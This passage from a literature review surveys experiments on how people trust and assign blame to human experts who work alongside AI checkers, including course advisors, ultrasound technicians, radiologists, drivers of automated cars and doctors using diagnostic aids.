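Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, repeated the design in a medical setting with 166 new participants. Participants imagined they were having an ultrasound scan for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that often forms in the leg, and watched a video of the technician at work. His job was to capture images that a diagnostician could interpret later.

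The video had two checkpoints. In the error versions, the technician lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image, and redid that part of the scan. Depending on the condition, he found the problem by consulting a reference book or asking an AI, or an AI monitoring the scan alerted him to it. In the versions without errors, the same checks confirmed that the scan was fine. All participants saw a successful scan in the end.

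Kim and colleagues then combined these participants with those from the advising experiment. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, and the drops did not differ significantly in size between advising and medicine. None of the three ratings of the AI changed significantly. The ratings of the team were somewhat lower after errors, but not significantly so. The combined analysis isn't a fully independent confirmation of the first result, because that result was based on almost half of the same participants.

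The medical ratings are still worth looking at separately. Each figure below is the average rating across the three trust statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Check | Technician's errors | Trust in technician | Trust in AI | Trust in team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Two, both caught | 5.56 | 5.19 | 5.52 |
| Automatic | None | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.74 |
| Technician-invoked | Two, both caught | 4.77 | 5.05 | 5.09 |
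| Technician-invoked | None | 5.29 | 4.59 | 5.12 |

Trust in the AI was slightly higher when it caught errors, by 0.19 points with the automatic check and 0.46 with the other. Differences of this size could easily be chance. In the combined data the average change was almost exactly zero, which implies that participants who gave advice trusted the AI slightly less after it caught a mistake. The direction of the effect therefore differs between the two experiments, and any extra trust is probably small.

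The AI gained little from being right. In the automatic condition with errors, the technician got both checkpoints wrong and the AI got both right, yet participants trusted the technician slightly more. When the technician invoked the check, they trusted the AI slightly more. The human-centred view can explain the small gain fairly easily, since the technician was doing the skilled work and the AI only commented on it. But Kim and colleagues did not test whether errors changed trust in the human significantly more than trust in the AI, so they describe the difference as a pattern, not an established effect.

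The ultrasound study also weakens the case that AI softens the penalty. The drops in willingness to use the expert again were in a different order:

| Check | Drop in advising | Drop in medicine | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.97 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Expert-invoked | 1.21 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Automatic | 0.61 | 1.35 | 0.98 |

In medicine, the automatic check was associated with the largest drop, mainly because participants were especially willing to use the technician again when the check ran and he made no errors (6.21, versus 4.59 without AI). Kim and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because its significance depends on the statistical method. Even so, no one would infer from the medical data alone that automatic monitoring protects experts from the consequences of their mistakes.

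In medicine, the automatic check did make the technician seem more expert. Averaged over sessions with and without errors, participants rated his expertise 5.71 with an automatic check and 4.61 when he used the reference book. Any credit for the AI's monitoring therefore seems to have gone to him. Part of the difference may come from the book, though, because a technician who stops twice to look something up may seem inexperienced, and no version showed him working without any checks. There was no such difference in advising.

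### Why catching an error might not earn trust

Kim and colleagues found that a visible AI check did little for the advisor's reputation. They suggest that a correction shows both that the session has a safeguard and that the advisor needed one. If these two effects roughly cancel out, that would explain the finding.

This is plausible, but it can fit almost any result, because researchers could attribute a rise in ratings to the safeguard and a fall to the advisor's weakness. To test the idea, they would have to ask participants separately how safe the session seemed and how much help the advisor needed. The team ratings come closest to measuring safety, and in advising they fell on two statements. If participants did notice a safeguard, it did not make up for the mistake.

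Participants also disagreed more about Sophia after a mistake. The standard deviation of the reuse ratings was 1.78 with a mistake and 1.22 without one, while opinions of the AI varied about equally in both cases. Perhaps some people were impressed that the mistake was revealed and others were put off by it. A simpler explanation is that ratings without a mistake averaged about 6 out of 7 and had little room to spread upwards.

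The two-message explanation also doesn't account for why trust in the AI stayed flat. It explains why the advisor might not benefit from the check, but a correction that exposes the advisor's weakness doesn't expose any weakness in the AI.

One possible explanation is that the AI was right in every session. Some participants saw it correctly flag a course and others saw it correctly approve a plan, so both groups had reason to think it worked. No participants compared it with a worse assistant, such as one that missed the error.

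That can't be the full explanation, because catching an error should be better evidence that the assistant checks plans than approving a valid one. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the assistant checks every course properly or that it approves everything. If it approves a valid plan, she learns nothing about which kind it is, because both kinds would approve it. If it flags a course that really is invalid, her confidence that it checks should rise from 50% to 100%. But if she was already 95% sure that the university had installed a working checker, her confidence can rise by only 5 percentage points, which would be hard to detect on a seven-point scale.

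The flat ratings make sense if participants assumed from the start that the AI could do its job. They may have expected software to be good at checking a course against fixed rules, and so been unimpressed when it caught an invalid one. The weakness of this explanation is that trust in the AI averaged only about 5 out of 7 in the ultrasound study, so it had room to rise. People may have had reservations about AI that one or two correct catches could not remove.

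Participants also saw that the AI had objected to a course, but not why. Their best evidence that the objection was sound was that Sophia, who had just made a mistake, accepted it. If the flag had quoted the degree rule, participants could have judged the objection for themselves and might have trusted the AI more.

The setting probably favoured the advisor too. The portal introduced the AI as Sophia's assistant, and Sophia chatted with the participant. People who regard the AI as her tool may see the catch as part of her service, much as they would credit an accountant and not the spreadsheet. This would support the human-centred view, but the result would then depend on how the university introduces the assistant.

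People can give an AI a good deal of credit when they are asked about responsibility instead of trust. In the driving experiments by Longin and colleagues, participants held an AI assistant far more responsible for a safe outcome than for a crash. Those experiments also compared an AI that was on with one that was off, while the AI in the course-planning experiment was always on and either had a mistake to catch or did not. Both sets of results could be right if people think the assistant helped but trust it no more than before.

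### A robo-advisor with a certificate

Another way to approach the question is to ask how much people care about signs of checking compared with signs of performance. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, compared the two among 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an advisor at an online bank invest as much of it as they liked. For three groups, the advisor was an AI called FinBot:

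- One group learned nothing about its quality.
- Another learned that TÜV, a well-known German inspection company, had certified it as meeting the necessary standards.
- A third learned that mathematical proofs guaranteed it would work correctly. This is formal verification, which covers every possible input and not just a set of test cases.

A fourth group dealt with a certified human advisor called Holger Müller.

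The labels did not increase trust in FinBot. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 without a label, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The labels also made no significant difference to how dependable FinBot seemed. They did affect how well people thought they understood it, with ratings of 2.95 without a label and 3.30 with the proof, so participants seem to have taken in at least some of the information.

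Tausch and colleagues see some hints that verification affected behaviour. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with the certificate or no label. But the averages were much closer, at about €56,000 with the proof and €51,700 without a label. Neither the averages nor the overall rankings differed significantly. Participants also invested imaginary money.

Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This had a very large effect on trust (d = 1.25). Ratings of dependability averaged 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Participants also read that market conditions had contributed to the result, so a loss was fairly weak evidence about how good the advisor was. A mathematical proof that FinBot followed its clients' preferences was arguably better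 evidence, yet participants cared much more about the returns.

The labels described FinBot itself, whereas the student's assistant checks a human. They also referred to a past check, while she watches the assistant at work. Tausch and colleagues suggest that formal verification had no effect partly because many participants may not have understood what it means. A message that marks a specific course as invalid is much easier to understand.

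Still, in both lines of research, people responded strongly to how well the party doing the main job had performed and weakly to signs that someone had checked the work. For the student, that party is the advisor. Participants judged Sophia by her mistake even though the schedule turned out fine, and judged the financial advisors by their returns even though the market was partly responsible.

The robo-advisor study also shows that a good result can raise trust in an AI. Participants trusted both FinBot and Holger Müller more after a gain. But FinBot had made the investments itself, and participants could see whether it had succeeded or failed. The course-planning assistant never picked a course, and it never missed an invalid one, so participants had no failure to compare its success with.

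## Who is blamed when an error gets through

In the course-planning experiment, every session ended with a valid schedule, so participants could lose trust in the advisor but had no harm to blame her for. If the invalid course had stayed in the plan and the student had graduated late, the AI's presence could have reduced the blame on the advisor, because a second checker also failed to stop the error. It could also have increased the blame if the AI had warned the advisor and she had carried on. Researchers have studied both situations, mostly by asking people to act as jurors or to read about car crashes, so these participants judge as onlookers who have lost nothing themselves.

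### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

The most useful comparison comes from a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two lawsuits that participants judged. In one, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

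The study involved 1,334 American adults. Each read about one case, in one of five versions, and decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. An answer of "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions:

| What the AI did | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
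|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Also missed it, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled the AI's flag, people were clearly more likely to side with the plaintiff. Compared with having no AI, the share who did so rose by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer.

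A joint miss made no significant difference in either case, but the samples were too small to rule one out. With roughly 130 people in each version, the 6-point drop for the brain bleed has a margin of error of about 12 points. Combining the two cases gives a drop of about 4 points, give or take 8. So people might blame the radiologist a little less when the AI also misses the problem, but this reduction is probably smaller than the increase in blame when he overrules the AI's flag.

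Participants could judge only the radiologist, so the study can't show whether they also blamed the AI, the company that made it or the hospital that bought it.

### Why the error rates mattered

When the AI had missed the abnormality, participants learned that 1% of the scans it clears do contain an abnormality (its false omission rate). When the AI had flagged the abnormality, they learned that 50% of its flags are wrong (its false discovery rate).

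Bernstein thinks people often mistakenly believe that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". He told the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) that such beliefs might explain why jurors are harder on radiologists who contradict an AI. The brain-bleed results for overruled flags fit this explanation, since disclosing that half of the AI's flags are wrong reduced the share siding with the plaintiff from 73% to 49%.

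The idea that jurors thought the AI was nearly perfect is harder to square with the cases where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. If jurors believed this, they should have concluded that the bleed was almost invisible and blamed the radiologist less, even without being told the AI's error rate. Perhaps jurors don't make this inference until they see a number. Learning that only 1% of cleared scans contain an abnormality may have made them think that anything the AI missed must have been hard to spot.

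Jurors could not tell from that false omission rate whether the AI was any good unless they also knew how common bleeds are. If 1% of the scans contain a bleed, a program that never flags anything will also have a false omission rate of 1%.

The 50% figure is also a questionable excuse, because a flag with an even chance of being right is a strong reason to look again when the patient may have a brain bleed.

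When participants were told the AI's error rates, they still found against the radiologist more often if the radiologist had overruled the AI's flag than if both had missed the problem. The difference was 15 percentage points for the brain bleed and 17 for the cancer.

### Cars with a second driver

Unlike the radiology study, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) included the AI as a possible target of blame in a set of driving experiments. Participants read about cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver, whose job was to monitor the primary driver and intervene if it made an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

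Awad and Levine use the term "Guardian", after a Toyota system, for cars in which the human drives and the machine supervises. This arrangement is close to an advisor with an AI overseer. The main difference is that the machine can take over the driving, whereas the student's assistant can only flag a problem. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human supervises.

Each car killed a pedestrian in one of two ways:

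- **Bad intervention:** the primary driver was on a safe course, and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian.
- **Missed intervention:** the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the secondary driver did nothing.

In the first experiment, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, from 0 to 100. After a bad intervention, the driver who had made the mistake was rated about 64 points higher than the one who hadn't. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

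A missed intervention is a joint miss, since both drivers should have acted. Here participants consistently rated the human higher:

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Human's extra blame, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
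| 5 | 2,000 | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

(The first three experiments combine ratings of blame and causation, and the first also includes cars with two human or two machine drivers.)

Awad and Levine attribute the gap to people blaming a machine less when it shares control with a human. In the first experiment, machines that failed to correct a human scored 53, while machines that did both jobs scored 68. The human may therefore get the larger share of blame without being blamed more than if he had acted alone. Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments couldn't show whether people blamed the human more or the machine less, because raising one teammate's responsibility on the slider lowered the other's.

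The fifth experiment, which used a nationally representative American sample, is the most important for judging the size of the effect. In it, the gap in blame between human and machine nearly disappeared. The published regression implies scores of roughly 69 for a human driver and 67 for the machine watching him. The difference is still statistically reliable across the two arrangements, and most demographic groups leaned towards blaming the human, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

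The results fit poorly with the role view. If people assigned blame by visible role, blame should have differed a good deal between driving and monitoring. In the fifth experiment, monitoring added only about 1 point to the blame score, which wasn't significant, and in the second it reduced the score by about 7. Being the monitor did make the machine blameworthy for staying silent, with scores of around 50 or more, but driving would have made it about as blameworthy.

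Awad and Levine worried that juries would blame car manufacturers too little when the driver and the car had both made a mistake, leaving manufacturers with little pressure to improve their cars. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though here the human had in fact made a mistake. They proposed top-down safety regulation, like the American laws of the 1960s that began to require cars to protect their occupants in a crash.

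### Crashes the driver could hardly avoid

A driver who is technically able to take over from an automated car may still have little chance of doing so in time. The finding mentioned earlier, that people blame drivers for crashes they couldn't reasonably avoid, comes from an experiment summarised by the British Psychological Society. In it, 250 licensed drivers considered a partially automated car that had been driving itself for a long while. The car suddenly prompted the human to take over, the human failed, and the car crashed.

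In some versions the driver had been paying attention, and in others the driver had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the car's entertainment system or by their own wandering thoughts. Participants rated how aware the driver was, how able the driver was to take control, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones on a scale from 0 to 100, even though they understood that distraction left the driver less able to prevent the crash. Their ratings of the driver's ability were almost unrelated to their ratings of responsibility. They blamed drivers as much for mind-wandering as for deliberately using the entertainment system, and they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when the driver was less able to respond.

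This is a problem for the influence view, which implies that a driver with less power over the outcome should get less blame. A fairly good reply is that the driver had influence earlier. Someone who watches a film instead of the road helps create the situation in which he can't react. Many participants reasoned similarly, writing that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have expected the automation to fail.

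The reply is weaker when someone's attention has drifted. Almost everyone who watches a machine that rarely fails for long periods loses focus, including trained pilots. Participants weren't told this and might have been more lenient if they had been. The same may be true of advisors. A student who hears that her advisor stopped checking because the assistant had been right for months may think he is lazy, though anyone in his position might have done the same.

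However, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people assigned the human less responsibility when a vehicle was more automated, partly because they thought the human had less control. The two findings are compatible if people excuse a driver for what the car's design prevents him from doing, but not for his own inattention. If so, an advisor would get more sympathy if the university's system registered plans without him than if he clicked "confirm" out of habit.

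### When people blame the machine more

Several other experiments found that people judge machines more harshly than humans, although Awad and Levine's result might suggest general leniency towards machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared a human driver with a self-driving car that made the same mistake, each as the only driver. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the machine somewhat more overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive in the second experiment.

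Franklin and colleagues found that participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving, which counts against the explanation that people expect machines to drive better and are disappointed when they don't. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that machines will meet it, but they had no data to test this.

The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. Average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. This helps explain why people could sometimes blame an advisor less when the AI missed the error too. A student who takes the AI's silence as a sign that the error was hard to spot may treat the advisor's miss like a mistake in a complex situation. She has no such reason to excuse him if she thinks any competent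 person or program would have caught it.

These experiments don't contradict the results for joint misses, because the cars had no human driver to blame. A study by Peng Liu and colleagues comes closer to contradicting them. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) explains that the study concerned cars in which a human supervises the automation and can take over. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed the driver for a crash the driver caused. Awad and Levine had found no reliable difference of this kind when only one driver made a mistake. Liu's team suggests that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative feelings.

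*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* found that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers in five of six accidents that were identical except for the driver. In the sixth, people blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up experiment traced this to how much more likely the human driver was to have foreseen the incident. Foresight may matter in the radiology cases too, since a flag shows the radiologist exactly what could be wrong.

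Some studies also find no difference in how people blame humans and machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three experiments with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third experiment, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. An AI that correctly flags an error has done what it should, so this pattern would leave most of the blame with the advisor who overrules it. If both miss the error, both have fallen short, and neither would clearly be excused.

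Actual patients may be less forgiving of machines than these onlookers were. In the Swedish interview study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. They felt that people naturally make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology not to. Two also pointed out that an AI's errors could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. The women were speaking as users, though about possible errors rather than ones they had suffered.

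### A jury divides the blame for a real crash

A jury has divided responsibility in a case that resembles a human and an AI both missing an error. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. Carrier Management (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

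Tesla argued at trial that McGee was to blame and that no driver-assistance system of this type could have prevented the crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury found McGee 67% responsible, which left Tesla with 33%. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed an appeal as pending that July.

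The jury blamed the human more, as Awad and Levine's results would suggest, but it also assigned the manufacturer a substantial share. One case can't establish how juries usually decide. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and wasn't a defendant, so he would pay nothing under the verdict, whatever share the jury gave him. He was also supervising the machine, whereas an AI overseer supervises the human. If a jury treated advising as the Tesla jury treated driving, a university could still bear a substantial share of the blame for an assistant that missed an error, even if the advisor was plainly careless.

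### Ignored warnings and shared misses

A student can end up with the same invalid plan whether the advisor overruled the AI's flag or both the advisor and the AI missed the error. The pivotality model gives the advisor's failure a score of 1 in both cases, but the mock jurors in the radiology study clearly saw a difference between these two kinds of failure.

The error looks more avoidable once the assistant has flagged the course, because the advisor then has better reason to doubt it and only has to check the rule book.

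Hindsight probably adds to this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who said that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out on the image. They can see it themselves, and the radiologist was trained and paid to see it. In an ordinary lawsuit, an expert points out the abnormality after the harm. When a radiologist has overruled an AI's flag, the AI pointed it out beforehand. The radiologist then can't object that the abnormality is obvious only in retrospect, but can still argue that the AI also flagged many abnormalities that weren't there.

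A fair judgement of an advisor who overruled a flag depends on how many other flags were wrong. An advisor who rejected fifty wrong flags and one correct one may have been exercising reasonable care, but a student with an invalid plan is likely to hear only about the correct one. Disclosing the AI's false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong, gives a jury some of that context. A record showing that the advisor looked up the rule before rejecting the flag might also help. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a related benefit for radiologists who read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

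When the advisor and the AI both miss an error, the student could conclude either that it was too obscure for anyone to catch or that the advisor had stopped looking because he relied on the AI. The radiology participants may have been split between these opposite readings, which would produce a small average effect. But nobody asked them for their reasons, and most of them may simply have ignored an AI that flagged nothing. AJMC notes that researchers don't yet know whether a second reading by the radiologist would help his defence when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

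### False alarms

None of these experiments covers an ordinary false alarm, in which an AI overseer objects to correct advice and the human expert decides whether to give in. The nearest case is Awad and Levine's bad intervention, where the human is driving safely until the machine takes control and swerves into a pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the machine, but the driver could not accept or reject its judgement.

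In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation before a patient came to harm. In one version, the physician followed the AI's advice to depart from standard care, which is a little like an advisor replacing a good course because of a mistaken flag. But the AI was recommending a treatment, not checking a decision the physician had already made.

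The gap matters because the radiology results give experts a reason to be overcautious. An advisor who knows people will judge him harshly for overruling a correct flag may accept flags he believes are wrong. The student could then lose a course she was entitled to take.

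## Whether it matters who starts the check and who has the final say

An advisor who fears blame for overruling a correct flag might protect himself without giving in to every warning, for example by working out his own answer before he looks at the assistant's. On the role view, how he runs the check should affect how people judge him even when the student ends up with the same plan.

Checks can differ in order, initiative and authority. Order is whether the human reaches a judgement before or after seeing the AI's output. Initiative is who starts the check. Authority is who has the final say and how much choice that person really has. In practice, the three tend to change together, since an AI that starts its own checks may also be able to block a plan. Few experiments vary only one of them.

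### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The best evidence on whether order matters comes from a follow-up by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, who also ran the radiology study of missed bleeds and cancers. They posted it as a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, and published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the study, 282 mock jurors considered one hypothetical lawsuit. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist who examined it for bleeding saw none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

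Half the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The other half read that he had looked at it twice, first without the AI and then with it, and had reached the same wrong conclusion. Of the jurors who read about a single look, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those who read about two. The difference is 22 percentage points, give or take about 11.

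In the team's earlier experiment, about 73% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist overruled a correct flag, and 56% did when there was no AI. Jurors seem to blame a radiologist who reads the scan beforehand about as much as one who had no AI, so an earlier reading may remove most of the extra blame for overruling a flag. This is only suggestive because it compares two separate experiments.

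According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers did not explore why. Jurors may have thought a radiologist who looked twice had tried harder. They may also have given him credit for independent judgement, since they knew what he thought of the scan before the AI could influence him. Or they may have thought the bleed was harder to see because he missed it twice. The radiologist rejected the AI's flag in both versions, so jurors can't have been objecting to him deferring to the AI.

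The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second version both adds a reading and places it before the AI's flag. Two more versions would help. In one, the radiologist would read the scan twice after seeing the flag, which shows effort but no independence. In the other, he would read it once beforehand and then dismiss the flag without rereading the scan, which shows independence but little effort.

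Either way, the result is hard to explain with the influence view, because the radiologist's decision was just as decisive in both versions and his extra reading changed nothing for the patient.

### The same order in front of a patient

Jurors judge harm that has already happened to someone else. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters when the doctor sees the AI's output, using people who imagined being the patient. In their second experiment, 570 people in Germany read about four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor either looked at the AI's output alongside the images or gave an independent assessment first. The table shows average trust in the medical decisions, on a scale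 from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Doctor viewed images and AI output together | Doctor assessed the images first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

(Trust averaged 5.17 when the doctor used no AI.)

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, trust was about half a point higher if the doctor assessed the images first, but when the AI only highlighted features, the order made no difference. This counts against diligence as the main explanation, at least for trust. If participants had been rewarding extra effort, trust should have risen in both cases, but it rose only where the AI could have biased the doctor toward a wrong diagnosis. This fits the written comments, in which many participants worried that doctors would rely on the AI too much, and one wanted the doctor to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

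The result may not carry over to a session that goes wrong. Participants never learned whether the AI agreed with the doctor, whereas an advisor who says a course is fine and then gets a flag has contradicted himself in front of the student. Order also had no significant effect on whether participants would follow the advice. Some people don't notice the order at all. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 108 respondents who misremembered whether the doctor had given an assessment first, though the pattern was the same when they included everyone who failed such checks.

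People have good reason to prefer doctors who think first. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says his team's work showed that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. He also points out that reading every scan twice takes longer. An advisor's work would also take longer if he had to look up every course before opening the assistant's report, and the university may have bought the assistant to save him that work.

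### Whether asking for a check looks careful or weak

An advisor who asks the assistant to check a plan may seem conscientious, or may seem not to know the degree rules. Medical researchers studied this problem long before current AI systems existed, because doctors worried about how they would look consulting a computer in front of a patient.

An early paper, *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), reports four experiments: two with students who played patients, one with 74 real patients in a clinic waiting room, and one with 131 medical students. Participants always rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. Saying that the aid came from a prestigious medical centre didn't help the doctors who used it.

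In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst and colleagues, 2013), participants rated an unaided doctor higher than one who consulted a computer, but not significantly higher than one who consulted an expert colleague. They therefore seem to have penalized the doctor for asking a machine rather than for needing help. People who believed that their health depended mainly on their own actions had more negative feelings about care that involved the computer.

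The penalty also depends on the outcome. In an experiment with 59 undergraduates, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, found that a doctor who used an aid got less credit for a correct diagnosis and less criticism for a wrong one. If the same pattern holds for advisors, one who runs a check will get less praise for a good plan but also less blame for a bad one.

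More recent findings are mixed. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed advertisements for family doctors to 1,276 American adults. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration, and the rest did not mention it. On a five-point scale, willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI and between 3.15 and 3.32 when it did. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic. The effects were fairly small, but they appeared even when the doctor used AI only for administration, which has no obvious bearing on a doctor's skill.

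In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, doctors who used AI support lost some trust in a high-risk case but not in a low-risk one. Schaffernak and colleagues found that a doctor whose AI only highlighted features earned slightly more trust than a doctor without AI. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, many people saw a doctor's use of AI as a sign that the doctor kept up with new technology. One said of a doctor who used AI, "I think I'd think more highly of them".

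These studies mostly compare doctors who use a machine with doctors who don't, so they provide little evidence on whether it matters who started the check. A more useful comparison is with a doctor who could have consulted a machine but didn't. *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid* (Pezzo, Nash and colleagues, 2021) found that such a doctor was not rated lower than one for whom no aid was mentioned, even after a bad outcome and even when participants knew that the aid was more accurate than the doctor. Ratings were lower if the doctor.skipped the aid because he didn't trust it and, to the researchers' surprise, higher if he skipped it because he thought he already knew what its diagnosis would be.

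Ratings were also low when a doctor consulted the aid and then ignored it. Together, these results give an advisor who can choose when to run a check an incentive to avoid some checks. If he suspects he will disagree with the assistant, he may look better by never asking.

### When the final say is a single option

An advisor can formally have the final say but have very little left to decide. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is the clearest test of how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Only participants whom the AI left with a single action felt less responsible for the final crash.

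Even participants with one option had some authority, because everyone had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. This is roughly level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if the person approves. Participants in this group refused in 22 of about 700 decisions. Refusing wouldn't have rescued the drone, and Faas and colleagues think this made it a "pseudo-choice". Having a veto did not make people feel responsible when the alternative was to do nothing.

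Accuracy improved only when the AI left one option, which in the first nine emergencies was always a correct one. Felt responsibility also did not fall gradually as the AI removed options. A university might therefore find it hard to design a system in which the AI prevents mistakes and its advisors still feel responsible.

It is less clear whether the AI took on the responsibility that these participants gave up. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that ratings of the AI did not differ between groups, but in their results they report a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

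All of these participants judged their own responsibility. They could see which actions the AI had greyed out, and they had a motive to excuse themselves after a crash. A student judging her advisor can't see what the AI has blocked and has no such motive. Like the observers in Douer and Meyer's paired experiment, she would probably overestimate how much the advisor had decided.

She might be more lenient if the screen showed that the software had ruled out every course but one. Some of the driving research on more automated vehicles suggests this. The drone experiment can't confirm it for users, but it does suggest that they would need to know whether the advisor had a second workable option. The number of options beyond that may not matter much.

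### Using the final say against the AI

An advisor with the final say can also reject the AI's advice, and users may object to this before anything has gone wrong. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), in *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consulted a computer program, which recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Participants then read that the doctor either had or had not followed the recommendation.

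When the test was non-invasive, participants who didn't yet know the diagnosis were about 20 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale if their doctor followed the program than if the doctor didn't. After they learned the diagnosis, the gap was about 31 points if the disease was serious and 17 if it wasn't. So most of the objection to not following the program did not depend on hindsight, though a bad outcome made it considerably stronger.

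This seems to conflict with *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, an interview study in which most participants said they would trust a doctor over an AI if the two disagreed. But the British doctor who rejected the program's advice was also refusing a test for a serious disease, and participants may have disliked that risk more than the disagreement. An advisor takes a similar risk with a student's graduation date by rejecting a flag, but not by rejecting a suggestion that the student take an easier elective.

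Older studies disagree about whether people blame a doctor more for overruling an aid. In a second experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, 320 students blamed a doctor who followed a mistaken aid less than one who had no aid. They blamed a doctor who overruled a correct aid about as much as one who had not used it.

In *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) used a more realistic method and got a harsher result. They sent a filmed malpractice trial to a national sample of 1,000 adults eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable verdicts. The case concerned possible appendicitis, and the decision aid was a scoring rule for the patient's symptoms. Jurors were especially likely to find against the doctor if he had used the score and then ignored it when it pointed to appendicitis. Among the 249 who found against him, those who were told he had ignored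 the aid also chose harsher punishments.

The radiology experiments agree with this second result, so an advisor can't count on his authority to protect him.

### A human review that removes the AI label

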